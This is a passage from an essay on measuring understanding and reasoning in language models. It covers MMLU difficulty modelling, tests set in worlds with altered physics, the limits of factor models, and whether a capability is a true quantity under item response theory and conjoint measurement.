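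All the models in the study are now old, so its rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. But newer work has found a related gap between noticing something and using it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes tests with pairs of engineering problems, one sound and one impossible. One of the weaker models noted the flaw in eight replies. In five of these it still gave numbers for a state that can't exist, such as the forces remaining in a structure under a load that would already have collapsed it, and in the other three it changed the inputs to make the problem solvable. In both of the study's main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible problems in all five designs. Unlike the impossible River Crossing puzzles, these problems can be answered correctly, by rejecting them, so an evaluator can learn something from a model's answers.

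### Difficulty and the number of steps

Right and wrong answers give little information about how a system produced them. In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson divided construct validity into nomothetic span, which is how scores relate to other variables, and construct representation, which concerns the processes people use to answer the items. Correlations between tests show nomothetic span. Researchers study the processes by predicting how hard each item will be from the steps it requires. If reasoning produces the answers, items that need more reasoning should be harder.

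Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, apply this idea to the 14,042 questions in MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty, b, from the answers of 1,000 open models and then fitted

bᵢ = β₀ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + β₉X₉ᵢ + eᵢ

The nine X's are features that software extracts from the text of question i. One is the length of the longest chain of operations the question requires, with more weight given to harder operations such as conditionals. Others include how rare the question's words are and how many names it contains.

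The nine features explained only 3.6% of the differences in difficulty. On questions not used in the fitting, they explained about 7% in science and mathematics and under 4% in other subjects. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A language-processing model that read the whole question, including the answer options, predicted only about 13% of the differences in difficulty, so neither method detects most of what makes an MMLU question hard from its text. The unexplained part could be retrieval, but it could also be reasoning that the features miss. Paquin and Jain expected science and mathematics to demand more reasoning, but the chain-length feature had almost the same effect there as in other subjects (about 0.06 units of difficulty for each unit of chain length). Only the effect of names differed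 significantly between the two groups of subjects under every statistical correction. Models' abilities in the two groups also correlated at 0.965.

The audit also shows how easily the test format can produce an apparent finding about how models reason. Across models, ability correlated at −0.77 with the change in accuracy as chains got longer, which suggested that stronger models cope worse with long chains. But a simulation without this effect gave −0.90. Weak models already score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy can't fall much. Once Paquin and Jain accounted for guessing in their statistical model, only a small effect remained.

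A clear relation between steps and difficulty would be evidence that answers depend on something like those steps. Its absence is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have counted the wrong steps. This is less of a problem with puzzles, because the researcher knows how many moves each one takes. But as the Tower of Hanoi shows, even a strong relation may reflect mistakes in carrying out a method rather than difficulty in working one out.

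### Altered items and written reasoning

An evaluator can also change an item so that a familiar answer no longer works. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models received observations from an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. They had to infer the law, formulate it and organise it into a set of rules, and they passed 6 of 15 trials.

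In four of the nine failures, Gemini went back to the familiar F = ma. In three, GPT-5.5 had the right rules but wrote them in a redundant, unstructured way, and in the other two, Claude failed to formulate the law properly. If reasoning means finding the law in the observations, up to 11 of the 15 trials were successful. With only five trials per model, the differences between the models may be due to chance.

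If accuracy drops when items are altered, the model probably relied on something the alteration removed, unless the change also made the items harder for any solver. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model hadn't merely memorised the originals, but it may still be using a shortcut that works on both versions.

A model's written reasoning can help locate its failures, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Shojaee and colleagues used their simulator to check the intermediate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, correct solutions came late, and at eight disks or more there were hardly any. However, written reasoning is also an output, and Shojaee and colleagues cite studies in which it didn't match the final answer.

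### Looking inside a model

Studies of a model's internal workings provide the most direct evidence of whether it meets a definition based on inner organization. Raju and Netrapalli mention a 2024 study in which Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. Those models would resemble system B in the haiku example.

A model might not use an internal signal that matches a concept. To find out whether it does, researchers need to change the signal and check that the model's answers change as predicted. Even then, the result covers only the models and tasks in the study, and it doesn't settle whether the mechanism amounts to understanding. If a model used a collection of heuristics to get every sum right, people who define understanding by performance would say that it understood addition, while people who require a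 single rule would disagree.

Under the performance definition, evidence about a model's internals still helps predict its performance. An evaluator who knows that a model relies on shortcuts has reason to look for sums where the shortcuts fail.

### A factor without understanding

Even with an agreed definition of understanding, a latent variable model can't by itself show that any system understands, because anything that varies between systems and affects all the tests will produce a factor.

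Imagine systems that are nothing but tables of stored answers. The smallest table covers 20% of all possible questions, the largest covers 80%, and the others are spread evenly between them. Now give every system several tests, each with 100 questions drawn at random. The size of the table has a variance of 0.030, and the luck of the draw adds 0.0022 on average. Any two tests therefore have a correlation of

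0.030 / (0.030 + 0.0022) = 0.93

A single factor will fit well, with loadings of about 0.97, and the tests will be highly reliable. An evaluator might call this factor "understanding", although no system in the sample understands anything if understanding requires more than stored answers.

In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, models defined concepts almost perfectly, so their definition scores could contribute little to a factor, even though being able to define a concept is presumably part of understanding it.

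### A scale without a cut-off

A latent variable model places systems on a scale, but whether a system understands is a yes-or-no question. A system's position on that scale, θ, is only relative to the sample average, and the average system may understand everything or nothing.

Evaluators have to take the cut-off from outside the model. They could decide that a system understands a concept if it gets 95% of a broad set of tasks right, then calculate the corresponding value of θ. The calculation is easy, but nothing in the model justifies choosing 95% over 90%. Exam boards have the same problem and use expert judgement to set pass marks.

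A measurement model can sort systems into two groups, as a test for a disease does, instead of placing them on a scale. If the systems clearly fall into a stronger and a weaker group, the model can find those groups, but it can't show that the stronger one understands. Understanding may also come in degrees, in which case people should say what a system understands and to what degree.

### Is the attribute a quantity?

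Scoring a capability numerically assumes that the capability is structured like numbers. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the relation "is at least as capable as". Numbers can represent this relation only if it obeys certain rules. For example, if system A is at least as capable as system B, and B is at least as capable as system C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

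AI systems can break this rule. Suppose we call one system more capable than another if it wins on most of three tests:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on tests 1 and 3, B beats C on tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on tests 2 and 3. No single number for each system can represent this relation.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argues that an attribute with a consistent order may still lack the comparable distances that would make it a quantity. Item response models assume that ability is a quantity, and Michell complains that psychometricians neither test this assumption nor mention it.

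He argues that the distances come from an assumption about error. Without error, a correct answer would show only that ability is at least as high as the item's difficulty, so answers would put systems in order but not show how far apart they are. Item response theory gets distances from the assumed shape of the error. Take the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination:

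P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

On an item with b = 0, systems at θ = 0, 1 and 2 have success rates of 50%, 73% and 88%, and the gaps between them are equal. Now write φ = exp(θ) and β = exp(b). The formula

P = φ / (φ + β)

gives exactly the same success rates, but the systems are now at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is nearly three times as large as the first. The answers fit both scales equally well. A claim that AI progress was faster in one year than in another may therefore depend on the choice of scale.

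Researchers can test for more than order. Under the theory of conjoint measurement, which Michell recommends, success rates must satisfy certain conditions if ability and difficulty combine by addition, as they do in the Rasch model. If system 1 does at least as well on item 2 as system 2 does on item 1, then θ₁ + e₂ ≥ θ₂ + e₁, where e is an item's easiness, −b. If system 2 does at least as well on item 3 as system 3 does on item 2, then θ₂ + e₃ ≥ θ₃ + e₂. Adding these inequalities and cancelling θ₂ and e₂ gives θ₁ + e₃ ≥ θ₃ + e₁, so system 1 must do at least as well on item 3 as system 3 does on item 1.

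These invented success rates break the condition:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The systems rank in the same order on every item, and the items rank in the same order of difficulty for every system. Both premises hold, since 40% is more than 30% and 80% is more than 70%. But 55% is less than 60%, so no additive scale can reproduce the table, even if we rescale the percentages while keeping their order. Evaluators can estimate success rates by giving a language model the same question hundreds of times, which makes this test far more practical for AI than for people. A failure would rule out the simple additive model, but it could also mean that the items differ in discrimination or measure more than one ability.

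Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to an earlier version of Michell's argument. Michell reports that they agreed psychometricians had not separately tested the hypothesis that the attributes they measure are quantities. But they said this is normal in science, because scientists always test hypotheses together and can't be sure which one is wrong when a prediction fails. Michell answers that researchers can provisionally accept the other assumptions and test this one. He looked through textbooks on item response theory and found that they attribute poor fit to problems such as extra dimensions or failures of local independence, and never to the attribute not being a quantity.

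I think Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that researchers can't test in isolation whether a capability is quantitative, but that doesn't explain why they so rarely try to test it at all. How much this assumption matters depends on the claim. An evaluator who says that one system reasons better than another only has to assume that systems can be consistently ordered by how well they reason. The claim that reasoning improved twice as much this year as last year requires reasoning to be a quantity, and a good fit to an item response model isn't enough to establish that.
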